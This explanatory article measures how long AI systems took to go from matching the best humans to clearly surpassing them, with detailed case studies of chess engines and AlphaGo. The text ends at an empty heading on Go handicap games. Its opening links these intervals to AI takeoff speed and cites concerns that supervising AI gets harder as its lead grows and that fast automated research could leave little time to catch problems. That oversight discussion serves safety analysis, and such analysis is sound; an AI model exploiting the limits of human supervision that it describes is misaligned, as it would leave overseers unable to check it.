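# How long AI has taken to go from human parity to clear superhuman performance

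## How the interval between parity and clear superiority is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have matched the best people at a growing number of tasks, starting with board games and now including some in mathematics and programming. In some fields they were far ahead within a year or two of catching up. In others they stayed near the human level for a decade, and some systems that matched experts in a laboratory did much worse outside it. How long it usually takes to go from matching people to far surpassing them depends partly on the historical record and partly on how one defines the start and the end.

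An AI system reaches parity when it performs about as well as a named group of people on a named test. A system is clearly superior when it is so far ahead that the best people almost never match it under fair conditions. The parity interval is the time from parity with the best people to clear superiority over them. If AI has reached the first point but not the second, the interval is open, and its length so far is a minimum.

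Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level general ability to far beyond it. People would have time to test each generation of systems and fix what went wrong if takeoff lasted decades, but almost none if it lasted weeks. The parity interval seems relevant because machines in past cases reached human level and kept improving, though only in one field at a time. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind, point out that supervising a system gets harder as its lead over the supervisor widens, and that automated research could leave very little calendar time to notice problems. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Chess programs never worked on their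 own successors, which is an obvious reason to doubt that past intervals apply to AI that does.

### Three durations

Discussions of how fast AI improves often conflate the time a machine takes to cross the whole range of human performance, the time it takes to go from parity to clear superiority, and the time between a claim of parity and reliable use.

The human range is the span of performance from a beginner to the best person in a field. AI took decades to cross it in chess, Go and draughts. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, a page from a research project on the future of AI, presents these games as evidence against the view, held by Eliezer Yudkowsky among others, that the range is narrow and AI would cross it quickly. In that view, the village idiot and Einstein are close together on any scale that also includes mice. The page also warns against concluding much from how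 widely people vary. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people would differ in ability whether or not brains were easy to improve, just as breaking random parts of a machine makes it worse without showing how to make it better. The parity interval begins at the top of the human range, and AI could cross the two at very different speeds. It could take fifty years to get from beginner to champion and two more to clearly surpass the champion, or the reverse.

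Reliable use can lag well behind a good score. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. They add that it may be only competent in practice, since most users cannot write the prompts that produce its best work. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also argue that a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, cannot replace testing a system on the work it will actually do. If such a trial overturns a claim of parity, the system reached parity only on the original test, and the parity interval for the task people cared about has not begun.

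### Parity with whom, and under what conditions

Whether a system has reached "human level" depends on which humans it is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare systems with adults who already have the relevant skill. They call a system "Competent" at the 50th percentile, "Expert" at the 90th, "Exceptional" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" only if it outperforms everyone. They place Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at the 99th percentile, and the later program Stockfish above all people. Burnell and colleagues prefer comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. A chess program could beat 99% of that sample and still lose to a strong club player.

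Comparing AI with the best people is statistically difficult because, as Burnell and colleagues note, the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Adding people to a sample can raise its top score but never lower it, so the fewer people are tested, the easier it is for an AI to beat the best of them.

The conditions under which people are tested matter as much as which people are tested. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined the human scores in SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks. The best systems beat the human baseline on six of them. On almost all of the tasks, people had answered only a small part of what the systems answered, as little as 3% of the test in one case. The human score was a majority vote of several workers on some tasks and an average of individuals on another. Workers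 on one reading task where the systems led were paid $3.60 an hour. The people tested were mostly hired online, and nobody had checked whether better-paid or better-trained readers would have done better. A parity date based on these scores therefore shows only when systems matched these workers under these conditions.

Time limits and tools also affect the human baseline. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR used research-engineering tasks on which people had eight hours to score as high as they could. METR notes that these people had access to AI tools, which may have raised their scores. Whether to allow such help depends on the comparison one wants. Morris and colleagues, for example, suggest comparing a driverless car with a driver who has modern driver assistance, because that is the realistic alternative.

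ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how much the choice of baseline can distort the trend in METR's measure, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes about half the time. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people changed those lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed their doubling time by less than 10%. This is mildly encouraging for measuring intervals, because such an error shifts the dates of parity and superiority together and distorts the gap between them less.

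A comparison should also account for the machine's hardware and cost. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* draws on a yearly rating list that ran each chess program on the hardware of its day, so part of a program's rise on the list comes from faster processors. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30–50% of progress to computing power, based on games between two versions of Stockfish. Cost matters because a system that matches an expert at a thousand times the price passes the test but will not replace anyone. Most older claims of parity would not meet *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities. Under it, developers should state how many people took the human test, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, how long they had, and how their test differed from the machine's.

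The human reference group can also improve during the interval. Bilalic and Vaci (2024), in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite chess players and argue that AI has improved human play. Today's best players may therefore be harder to beat than those a machine first equalled.

### Three tests for the end

The simplest sign of clear superiority is that the best human players stop winning. This test needs a direct contest, top players willing to keep playing, rules that both sides accept as fair, and more games than most exhibition matches provide. Even ten wins in ten games cannot rule out an opponent who wins one game in four, because a player with a 26% chance of winning each game would still lose all ten about one time in twenty.

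A second test is whether the measured margin has passed a threshold stated in advance. It works on any scale with room above the best people, but the threshold has to concern the size of the lead. The threshold in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) also depends on the number of tasks. The paper compares an agent with groups of experts under the same constraints, including price caps, and divides the average difference in quality by that difference's standard error. A result of 2 or more counts as a superhuman margin. Because the standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, a lead of one tenth of the task-to-task spread gives a result of 1 on 100 tasks and 2 on 400, though the agent is no better. The result is therefore evidence that a lead exists but a poor measure of its size. Dividing by the standard deviation (SD) of performance among members of the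 profession avoids this problem, provided enough of them take the same test.

A third test is whether a human partner still improves the result. Testers compare the system alone with the system plus an expert, and the interval ends when the expert adds nothing. This suits fields without contests, such as diagnosis, as long as the true outcome eventually becomes known. It is the most practical of the tests but also the easiest to misread. An expert may add nothing because the interface is poor or because people are bad at knowing when to overrule a machine. An expert who can examine the patient may also keep improving on the results of a system that sees only the scan, however well it reads scans.

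### The same history, different intervals

Games have a scale suited to measuring margins. The Elo rating expresses playing strength so that the difference between two ratings gives the expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

For a player rated 100 points higher, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is about 0.64, so the stronger player should take about 64% of the points available in their games.

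The chess ratings in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) can illustrate how the choice of threshold affects the interval. In 2006 the best program was rated 2902 and the best human 2851. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558. For illustration only, this example assumes that the best program's rating rose linearly between those dates, by about 47 points a year, and that the best human rating stayed constant.

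| Lead required | Expected score | Time after 2006 until the program has that lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | already there |
| 100 points | 64% | about 1 year |
| 200 points | 76% | about 3 years |
| 400 points | 91% | about 7½ years |
| 800 points | 99% | not reached by July 2020 |

The rows apply different thresholds to the same history. A threshold of 100 points gives an interval of one year, and 400 points gives more than seven years. The 800-point threshold had still not been reached in 2020. Using Magnus Carlsen's later record of 2882 as the human mark would make each crossing about eight months later.

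A rating gap of 100 points is too small to show that people "almost never match the system", because the weaker side still scores more than a third of the maximum. At 400 points the human scores 9%, which could come from 18 draws and 82 losses in 100 games, so the best people may have stopped winning by then. The formula assumes that both sides belong to one pool of players, but chess computers earn their ratings mainly against other computers, so a gap of several hundred points between a program and a grandmaster is an extrapolation.

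### Why superiority can go unseen

Most fields have no rating scale, and many tests become unreliable near the human level because wrong answers in the key set a floor on measured error rates. If 5% of the key is wrong, a perfect system will appear to make 5% errors. If the best people actually err on 5% of questions and a machine on 0.5%, the test will show roughly 10% against 5.5%, and a tenfold advantage will look less than twofold. Wrong keys are fairly common. For example, Declerck and colleagues found a question whose official answer was that it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, even though the accompanying passage described shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo.

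Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, uses chess to make the broader argument that human grading becomes unreliable once programs surpass the graders. If researchers in 1970 had decided to measure chess programs by having grandmasters grade their moves, the method would have ranked programs correctly for decades. By the late 1990s it would have begun to fail, because the moves grandmasters favour are not always the ones that win, and some years later the grades would have been meaningless. Chess avoided this problem because programs can be ranked by the results of their games against one another. Medicine has no such built-in measure, so a system that spots a cancer no radiologist can see is marked wrong unless somebody checks a year later which patients fell ill. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* notes that the usual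 standard of truth for this eye disease, which doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye, is the pooled opinion of several experts. Even perfect agreement with that panel cannot show that a machine is better than the panel.

Manheim's argument has limits, which the essay partly acknowledges. Superiority is visible when an AI system produces a valid proof of something no mathematician could prove, or has a lower accident rate than people. It is harder to detect when human judgement is the only measure, or when both people and AI can get a perfect score. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) goes further, finding no current approach entirely satisfactory once a system outperforms the collective efforts of humanity on a task.

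The interval becomes hard to measure when the available tests become too easy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 12 hours. The model had nearly exhausted the available tasks, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a range this wide, researchers can't tell when a model crossed a threshold inside it. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

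### How AI Impacts dated the human range

The best-known attempt to collect such dates is a set of pages that AI Impacts (2020) published on chess, Go, image classification and a few other tasks. For each task, the researchers choose a measure of performance, identify the levels of a beginner and the best human, look for the first program to reach each level, and count the years between the two. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) measures performance in the strategy video game by whether people and programs can beat one another.

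AI Impacts is open about its sources, which are often poor. The start date for chess comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose sources AI Impacts could not find, and other figures come from Wikipedia. AI Impacts does not treat Deep Blue's match win as proof that the computer was stronger overall than Kasparov, so it puts the crossing at 2006. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the same Swedish rating list to put it at 2005. A one-year difference could double or halve a short parity interval, though it hardly matters for a crossing that took about half a century.

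For Go, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the early levels using what she calls informed guesses and infers the final date. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match in May 2017. That October, DeepMind revealed a version that had beaten the May version in 89 of 100 games, a lead of about 360 Elo points. So even if the May version would have won only a little over 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the later version should win more than half. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that an advantage over an older program carries over in full to games against a person.

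AI Impacts' pages use "superhuman" to mean just past the best human rating, which is parity with the best people rather than clear superiority. They then measure the time from that point to the best performance on record when they were written, with no criterion for when the lead became decisive. Coverage is also thin, and *Range of human performance*, the index on the AI Impacts wiki, is a stub last modified in October 2022. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a later independent project, set out to answer the same question for more fields but largely changed course, in part because developers had tested some programs only against experts, which left no date for average skill. It started from a prompt about intellectual skills "where machines have surpassed humans", which excludes every field where AI stalled before surpassing humans.

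## Chess

In 1957 Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 mainframe became the first to play complete games of chess. It took about eight minutes per move, according to Internet Chess Club's *A Chronology of Computer Chess* (2025). AI Impacts puts the program's strength at about 800 Elo, roughly that of an adult beginner, so programs spent almost no time below the human range. They then took four or five decades to reach the top of that range.

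### From beginner to grandmaster

In 1968 David Levy, the Scottish champion, bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, though the program CHESS 4.7 won one game of their match and drew another. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* lists the milestones that followed. In the early 1980s, Cray Blitz and Belle earned ratings above 2200, the usual threshold for a master. HiTech passed 2400, the level of an international master, in 1988. That year Deep Thought, built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen. Its rating of 2552 was above the 2500 required for the grandmaster title.

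Garry Kasparov, the world champion, said at the end of 1988 that no computer would ever beat him or Anatoly Karpov, the previous champion. He had beaten 32 chess computers in simultaneous games in 1985, and he won both games against Deep Thought in 1989.

Hans Berliner, who had built HiTech, and his colleagues concluded in 1990 that searching deeper without adding chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu and the rest of the Deep Thought team projected instead that a machine looking 14 or 15 plies ahead (a ply is one move by one side) would reach a rating of 3400. As Regan notes, the machine they later built fell between the two forecasts.

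### How programs search

A chess program searches possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best score if both sides choose well. The score comes from an evaluation function, which counts material (a queen is worth about nine pawns) and adjusts for factors such as king safety.

Chess is difficult to search because there are so many positions. With about 35 legal moves at each turn, a program looking ten plies ahead faces about 2.8 quadrillion sequences. Alpha-beta pruning removes most of them without changing the answer. Once the program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies. Regan estimates that good pruning cuts the effective number of choices per ply to about six, which leaves about 60 million sequences. At 200 million positions a second, the full search would take about 160 days and the pruned search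 about a third of a second. Later programs cut the effective number of choices per ply to below two by searching unpromising moves less deeply. They can miss something this way, but the extra depth more than makes up for it.

Ken Thompson played versions of Belle against each other and found that each extra ply of search depth added about 200 Elo. If each extra ply requires six times as much computing, that is about 77 points per doubling of speed, close to the 70 that computer chess enthusiasts often quote. In a follow-up experiment, the gains were smaller beyond seven plies.

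### The matches around parity

IBM hired the Deep Thought team, whose next machine, Deep Blue, lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996 and beat him 3½–2½ in May 1997. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, team member Murray Campbell explains that between the matches they roughly doubled the machine's speed, improved its chips to recognise more features of a position, and had grandmasters play practice games against it. Campbell still thought a draw was the most likely result, and he expected one even going into the final game.

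A win by one point in six games is weak evidence of superiority. If two equal players draw half their games, each has about a 39% chance of scoring 3½ or more in a six-game match. Kasparov was also ahead 6½–5½ over the two matches, although the machine had changed between them. IBM declined a rematch, so there were no further games to add to the sample.

Regan tried to get more information from the few games available by rating the moves instead of the results. The method compares each move with the evaluations of Rybka 3, a strong later engine, and converts the accuracy of the moves into a rating on the human scale. The margins in the table are two standard errors.

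| Match | Machine's score | Machine's move rating | Human's move rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 1996 | 2–4 | 2915 ± 200 | 2610 ± 235 |
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 1997 | 3½–2½ | 2850 ± 190 | 2585 ± 260 |
| Deep Fritz–Kramnik, 2002 | 4–4 | 3055 ± 140 | 2885 ± 155 |
| Deep Junior–Kasparov, 2003 | 3–3 | 2855 ± 275 | 2750 ± 305 |
| Fritz X3D–Kasparov, 2003 | 2–2 | 2955 ± 175 | 2475 ± 395 |
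| Hydra–Adams, 2005 | 5½–½ | 3160 ± 115 | 2825 ± 175 |
| Deep Fritz–Kramnik, 2006 | 4–2 | 2985 ± 160 | 2740 ± 265 |

The machine has the higher move rating in every row, including the match it lost. These ratings probably overstate the machines' strength, because the method raises a player's rating for playing like Rybka and, as Regan acknowledges, gives little credit for setting the opponent difficult problems. Deep Blue's rating was no higher in 1997 than in 1996, so the ratings do not confirm that it overtook Kasparov between the two matches.

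The three drawn matches of 2002 and 2003 suggest that the best machines and the best people were still about equal five or six years after Deep Blue's win. Vladimir Kramnik had taken the world title from Kasparov in 2000, and neither could beat a commercial program. Hydra's result against the English grandmaster Michael Adams is the first in the table that looks lopsided, and the only one in which the ranges for machine and human do not overlap. Hydra scored 5½ out of 6, which corresponds to a lead of about 400 rating points. But Adams was never world champion, and Kramnik did better the next year, when he drew four games with Deep Fritz and lost two.

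### The rating crossing of 2006

AI Impacts dates chess programs surpassing the best human players to 2006, because Rybka 1.2's rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list passed Kasparov's record rating that year. Counting from Bernstein's program, chess programs took about 49 years to cross the whole human range.

Part of the gap between 1997 and 2006 is due to the price of the hardware. Deep Blue, which could compete with the world champion in 1997, was an expensive supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips. It never appeared on the Swedish list, which covers programs on ordinary computers. Software for a home computer could compete with the world champion in 2006.

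The later date also depends on comparing a computer rating list with the human one, and very few games connect the two. According to Regan, people and machines played only in the low hundreds of notable games under tournament conditions over 40 years, with a dozen at most for any one version of a machine. If the Swedish list rated programs 100 points too high, the crossing would fall about two years later, given how fast programs were then improving.

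An engine's rating depends on the list, because each list has its own pool of opponents and its own conditions. In February 2026, the engine Stockfish 18 had a rating of 3612 on the list in Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*. Its rating that month was almost 500 points higher, at 4103, on a list for games with shuffled starting positions, which *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026) reproduces.

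Changes within one list are more informative. The top rating on the Swedish list rose from 1631 in 1984 to 2902 in 2006, or about 58 points a year, and then by about 47 points a year until 2020. Progress slowed slightly after programs passed the best human players, but the ratings show no abrupt change at that point.

### Better machines and better programs

Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) tested how much of this rise came from software. It limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a 2016 program with a conventional evaluation function, could examine until it played at Kasparov's level. Hippke first estimated that a 1994 home computer could have run the program at that level. The follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, used measured Stockfish speeds on old processors instead of general speed ratings and moved the date to 1997. Programs of the time did not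 reach that level on home computers until about 2006, so better software was equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress.

In the same experiment, Stockfish gained much less from extra computing power when it already had a lot. Halving its computing power lowered its rating by only 14 Elo points at the top of the range tested, but by 335 at the bottom. Any single figure for Elo per doubling, including the popular 70, therefore holds over only part of that range.

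Some of the apparent gain from better chess software since 1997 is due to the faster hardware developers used to test it. Regan notes that developers now set the weights in an evaluation function by testing on a massive scale, and Stockfish's developers check changes over thousands of fast games. That much testing was impractical on the computers of 1997, so programmers then lacked more than the right ideas. Whatever its source, the gain from newer software is large. Regan cites a 2014 experiment in which a then-current engine on a smartphone trounced a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times faster.

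The evaluation function changed after 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by self-play, or playing against copies of itself. AlphaZero evaluated positions with a neural network and used no human games. The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero copied the approach, and Stockfish added a neural network in 2020.

### Games at odds

Once people lose nearly every game to engines on equal terms, playing more such games does little to measure how far behind they are. The same problem arises between engines. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* matched Stockfish against the 1990s program Rebel 6, and Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which sets a minimum for the gap but no maximum. In odds games, the engine starts without one of its pieces, which makes the games competitive again.

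Engines had played grandmasters at odds since at least 2007, but the recent results are much more striking. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports two matches at fast time limits in which the engine gave up a knight. In March 2024 the Czech grandmaster David Navara beat it by six wins to two, with two draws. In December, after the developers had trained a network specifically for odds play, the American Awonder Liang, rated almost the same as Navara, won one game, lost six and drew seven. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that in 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost to the engine 14–2 at knight odds and 9½–4½ at rook odds.

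In early 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. According to the project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), several grandmasters and nine international masters fell well short before Jeffery Xiong, who has a blitz rating above 2700, won 20–14.

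These were all fast games, and the time limit greatly affects the results. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a tournament with a classical time limit of 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. At rook odds, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166, for a performance rating of 2321. In blitz at the same odds, its performance rating against top-50 grandmasters was 2909. The organisers estimate that an even classical match would need an opponent rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds. If this is right, a player rated 2850 should still score about 80% against the engine in slow games with an extra knight. The knight estimate rests on few games, but it suggests that the engine's advantage over the best human players, though large, is worth less than a knight when they have time to think.

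Winning with an extra rook was also harder than it sounds. Nobody in Jerusalem did it with an accuracy score below 97%. One likely reason is that players make larger errors when either side is ahead. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, by Regan, Biswas and Zhou, found this effect and showed that it is much stronger in people than in computers.

### Human-computer teams

In 1998 Kasparov proposed a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer, and played the first such match against Veselin Topalov in León. Eight online "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 allowed any kind of help. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identifies the first tournament's winners as two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, rated 1685 and 1398. With three ordinary computers and four engines, they beat a grandmaster 2½–1½ in the final.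 The grandmaster also had computers and a human partner rated over 2600.

*centaurs of vibe coding* recounts Kasparov's conclusion that the pair had been the best at "coaching" their computers. He thought they had beaten both stronger players and stronger machines because they had a good process for deciding what the engines should examine. A four-game final decided by one point is not enough evidence to establish this.

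A simulation in *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) gives the idea better support. It paired Maia, a program that imitates human players rated about 1900, with a Leela network of similar strength. Whenever the two disagreed, a "manager" program chose between their moves. Against a weak version of Stockfish, Maia alone scored 40% and Leela 35%. With a much stronger chess engine as manager, the team scored at most 50%. It scored 54% with a manager trained only on the outcomes of the team's own games, without access to the suggested moves. Choosing based on the partners' strengths therefore worked better than choosing based on chess skill, which is roughly what Kasparov had claimed.

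The benefit disappeared as the partners became unequal. With a much stronger Leela network in the team, neither manager could improve on Leela alone. An idealised manager that could look ahead at how everyone would play still did better than Leela alone, so the weaker partner had useful moves, but the practical managers could not identify them.

It is hard to settle whether real teams were better than engines alone. Shoresh and Loewenstein report that a team took first place in all eight freestyle events. Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares the quality of the teams' moves with that of engines playing alone in the same years. Teams accounted for 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the choices of Stockfish 4, a stronger engine from 2013, but they did slightly worse than the engines when measured by the average size of their errors. In an early sign that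 teams could lose to engines alone, an engine running on 32 processors without human help came first in the qualifier for the sixth event, according to Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*.

The most direct evidence comes from a 2014 tournament in which 30 participants chose each round whether to play as a human–engine team or let the engine play alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that after 18 of 29 rounds the teams led the engines 53½–42½, a lead of about 40 Elo points, or about 30 after correcting for the teams having White more often. Chance could explain a lead of this size over 96 games. One private engine on particularly powerful hardware scored even against the teams, so whatever the humans added was small enough for better hardware to replace. Still, the result contradicts the claim, which the website *ai chess* repeats, that engines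 alone had surpassed teams by 2014.

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes winning a game in 2017 with an opening idea that both people and engines had overlooked. Edwards later won the 32nd world championship with only two wins, one of them through an opponent's clerical error. Strong events now regularly end with every game drawn, which Edwards attributes to neural-network engines. This could mean that people have nothing left to add, but every game would also be drawn if both sides played almost perfectly. Since every serious competitor uses an engine, these events do not compare human-engine teams with engines playing alone.

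### The length of the interval

The three tests give different answers, even when the start and the end come from the same kind of evidence as far as possible.

| Test | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best people stop winning | Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | Kramnik loses to Deep Fritz without winning a game, 2006 | about 9 years |
| A lead of 400 rating points | Rybka passes Kasparov's record, 2006 | The top program is 400 points ahead, 2013–14 (interpolated) | about 7½ years |
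| A human partner adds nothing | Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | Some time after 2017, probably by 2023 | about 20 to 26 years |

A reasonable single figure for chess is eight or nine years, from a match win that showed rough equality to the point where the best players no longer won games. Starting from the drawn match of 2002 would shorten this to four years, and ending with Hydra's win over Adams would subtract one year. The interval would be zero if it ran from the rating crossing to Kramnik's defeat, since both happened in the same year, but this counts the years that a home computer needed to catch up with a supercomputer as part of the approach to parity.

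Changing the margin that counts as clear superiority changes the answer even more. If engines must beat elite grandmasters at knight odds, they first did so in fast games in 2024, 18 years after their ratings passed those of the top humans. They have not yet shown they can do it against the best players in slow games. If the standard is that a human partner no longer improves an engine's play, the gap is 11 to 17 years when counted from 2006 instead of 1997.

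## Go

In Go, computers matched the best human players almost twenty years later than in chess, but then became clearly better much faster. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Grace dates the first Go program to 1968 and estimates that programs had passed human beginners by 1987. In early 2015 the best programs were still no better than strong amateurs.

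### Before AlphaGo

The search methods that worked in chess failed in Go, partly because Go has far more possible games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives typical figures of 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game for Go, against 35 and 80 for chess. That makes about 10^360 possible sequences of moves in Go and 10^124 in chess. The larger problem was judging positions. Counting pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning in chess but not in Go, where all stones are alike and a group's survival can depend on a stone on the far side of the board.

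Monte Carlo methods avoid such judgements. The program plays the game to the end many times from a given position, using quick, partly random moves, and scores the position by how often each side wins. These simulated games are called rollouts. This alone produced only weak amateur play. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, spends more of the rollouts on moves that have done well so far and builds a tree of the most promising continuations. Programs that combined this method with move suggestions learned from expert games reached a strong amateur level.

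According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, the programs Zen and Crazy Stone had beaten professionals of the highest rank, 9 dan, when given a handicap of four or five extra stones on the board at the start. No program had beaten any professional in an even game on a full-sized board, and experts thought such a win was at least a decade away.

### How AlphaGo chooses a move

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search but added two kinds of neural network. One kind, the policy network, suggests moves. It learned to predict expert moves by training on 30 million positions from the online server KGS, and it was right 57% of the time on new positions, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. DeepMind then improved a copy through self-play. Without search, this copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

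A value network estimates who will win from a position. When DeepMind trained one on whole human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions differ by one stone but share the same outcome. DeepMind solved this by taking just one position from each of 30 million self-play games. A single evaluation was then nearly as accurate as rollouts with the self-play policy network and used one 15,000th of the computation.

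To choose a move, AlphaGo repeats four steps many times:

1. It follows the tree from the current position. At each turn it takes the move with the highest total of average result so far plus a bonus. The bonus is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. A move with a probability of 40% starts with a bonus proportional to 0.40, which falls to 0.04 after nine visits.
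2. When it reaches a new position, the policy network assigns a probability to every legal move.
3. The value network scores the position, a rollout plays the game to the end, and AlphaGo averages the two results.
4. AlphaGo adds this score to the running average of each move along the path.

After searching, AlphaGo plays the move it visited most often. The policy network trained to imitate people worked better in this search than the stronger version trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a wider variety of promising moves. Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and it won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone when giving that program a four-stone handicap.

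### Five matches in two years

The table shows the main versions, with the ratings DeepMind published in October 2017.

| Version | Result | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat leading professionals 60–0 online around New Year 2017, then Ke Jie 3–0 in May | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, published October 2017 | 5,185 |

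Fan Hui was the European champion but only a 2-dan professional, so that match is little evidence of parity with the best players. Lee Sedol had won 18 international titles, so AlphaGo's win over him is good evidence of parity. It is weak evidence of anything more, since a player facing an equal opponent would win by 4–1 or better about 19% of the time. Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, wrote, "It may defeat Lee Sedol, but not me," in a post quoted by Sixth Tone.

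An unknown online player named Master then began beating elite professionals, and on 4 January 2017 it emerged that Master was a new version of AlphaGo. Its 60 straight wins are much stronger evidence of superhuman play than the match with Lee. If its opponents had even a 5% chance of winning each game, they would lose all 60 less than one time in twenty. Fortune's *Google’s AlphaGo Just Beat the Top Chinese Go Master Again* (2017) reports that when Ke played AlphaGo in May, AlphaGo won the best-of-three match in the first two games.

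AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains that DeepMind also removed the rollouts and the hand-designed descriptions of the board, and merged the policy and value networks into one. The main addition was a tree search inside the training loop. At each move of a self-play game, the search usually found better moves than the network suggested by itself. Training then brought the network's suggestions closer to the search's choices and its predicted results closer to the actual ones, which made the next searches stronger. Starting from random play, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee in 36 hours. After three days it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, using 4 of Google's AI chips against AlphaGo Lee's 48.

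Much of the improvement came before DeepMind stopped using human games. AlphaGo Master had the same new network design and training method as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games. Master was 1,119 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee, while AlphaGo Zero was only 327 points above Master. By the Elo formula, Master's expected score against AlphaGo Lee is 99.8%, and AlphaGo Zero's against Master is 87%, close to the 89 games in 100 that AlphaGo Zero won.

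As in chess, these ratings come mainly from games between programs. *Truth from Zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players. Taken literally, that gap means a top professional would win less than one game in 5,000.

### Thirty years and one year

Grace estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to progress from beginner to superhuman play, from before 1987 to 2017. AlphaGo took 10 to 14 months to go from beating Lee to beating everyone. These figures can both be right because the first covers the whole human range and the second starts at the top of it. Most of the 30 years passed before programs used deep neural networks, a much better method that arrived just before AlphaGo's 10 to 14 months of progress.

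A chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) shows Crazy Stone with a rating of about 1,900 points. AlphaGo Zero's rating was more than 3,000 points higher, about two years after AlphaGo's first match. The best chess programs, by contrast, gained about 50 points a year both before and after they passed the best human players. DeepMind used far more hardware for Go than earlier developers had, which probably also shortened the interval.

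The short interval in Go is poor evidence that the human range is narrow. If the same methods had arrived when programs were still beginners, programs might also have crossed the human range in only a year or two. AlphaGo Zero crossed it in less than two days of training, though that figure excludes the years of research needed to design the training run.

Grace's end date of 2017 is also cautious, since the match with Lee supports 2016. If the parity interval started in 2017, it would be close to zero.

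### Handicap games against professionals

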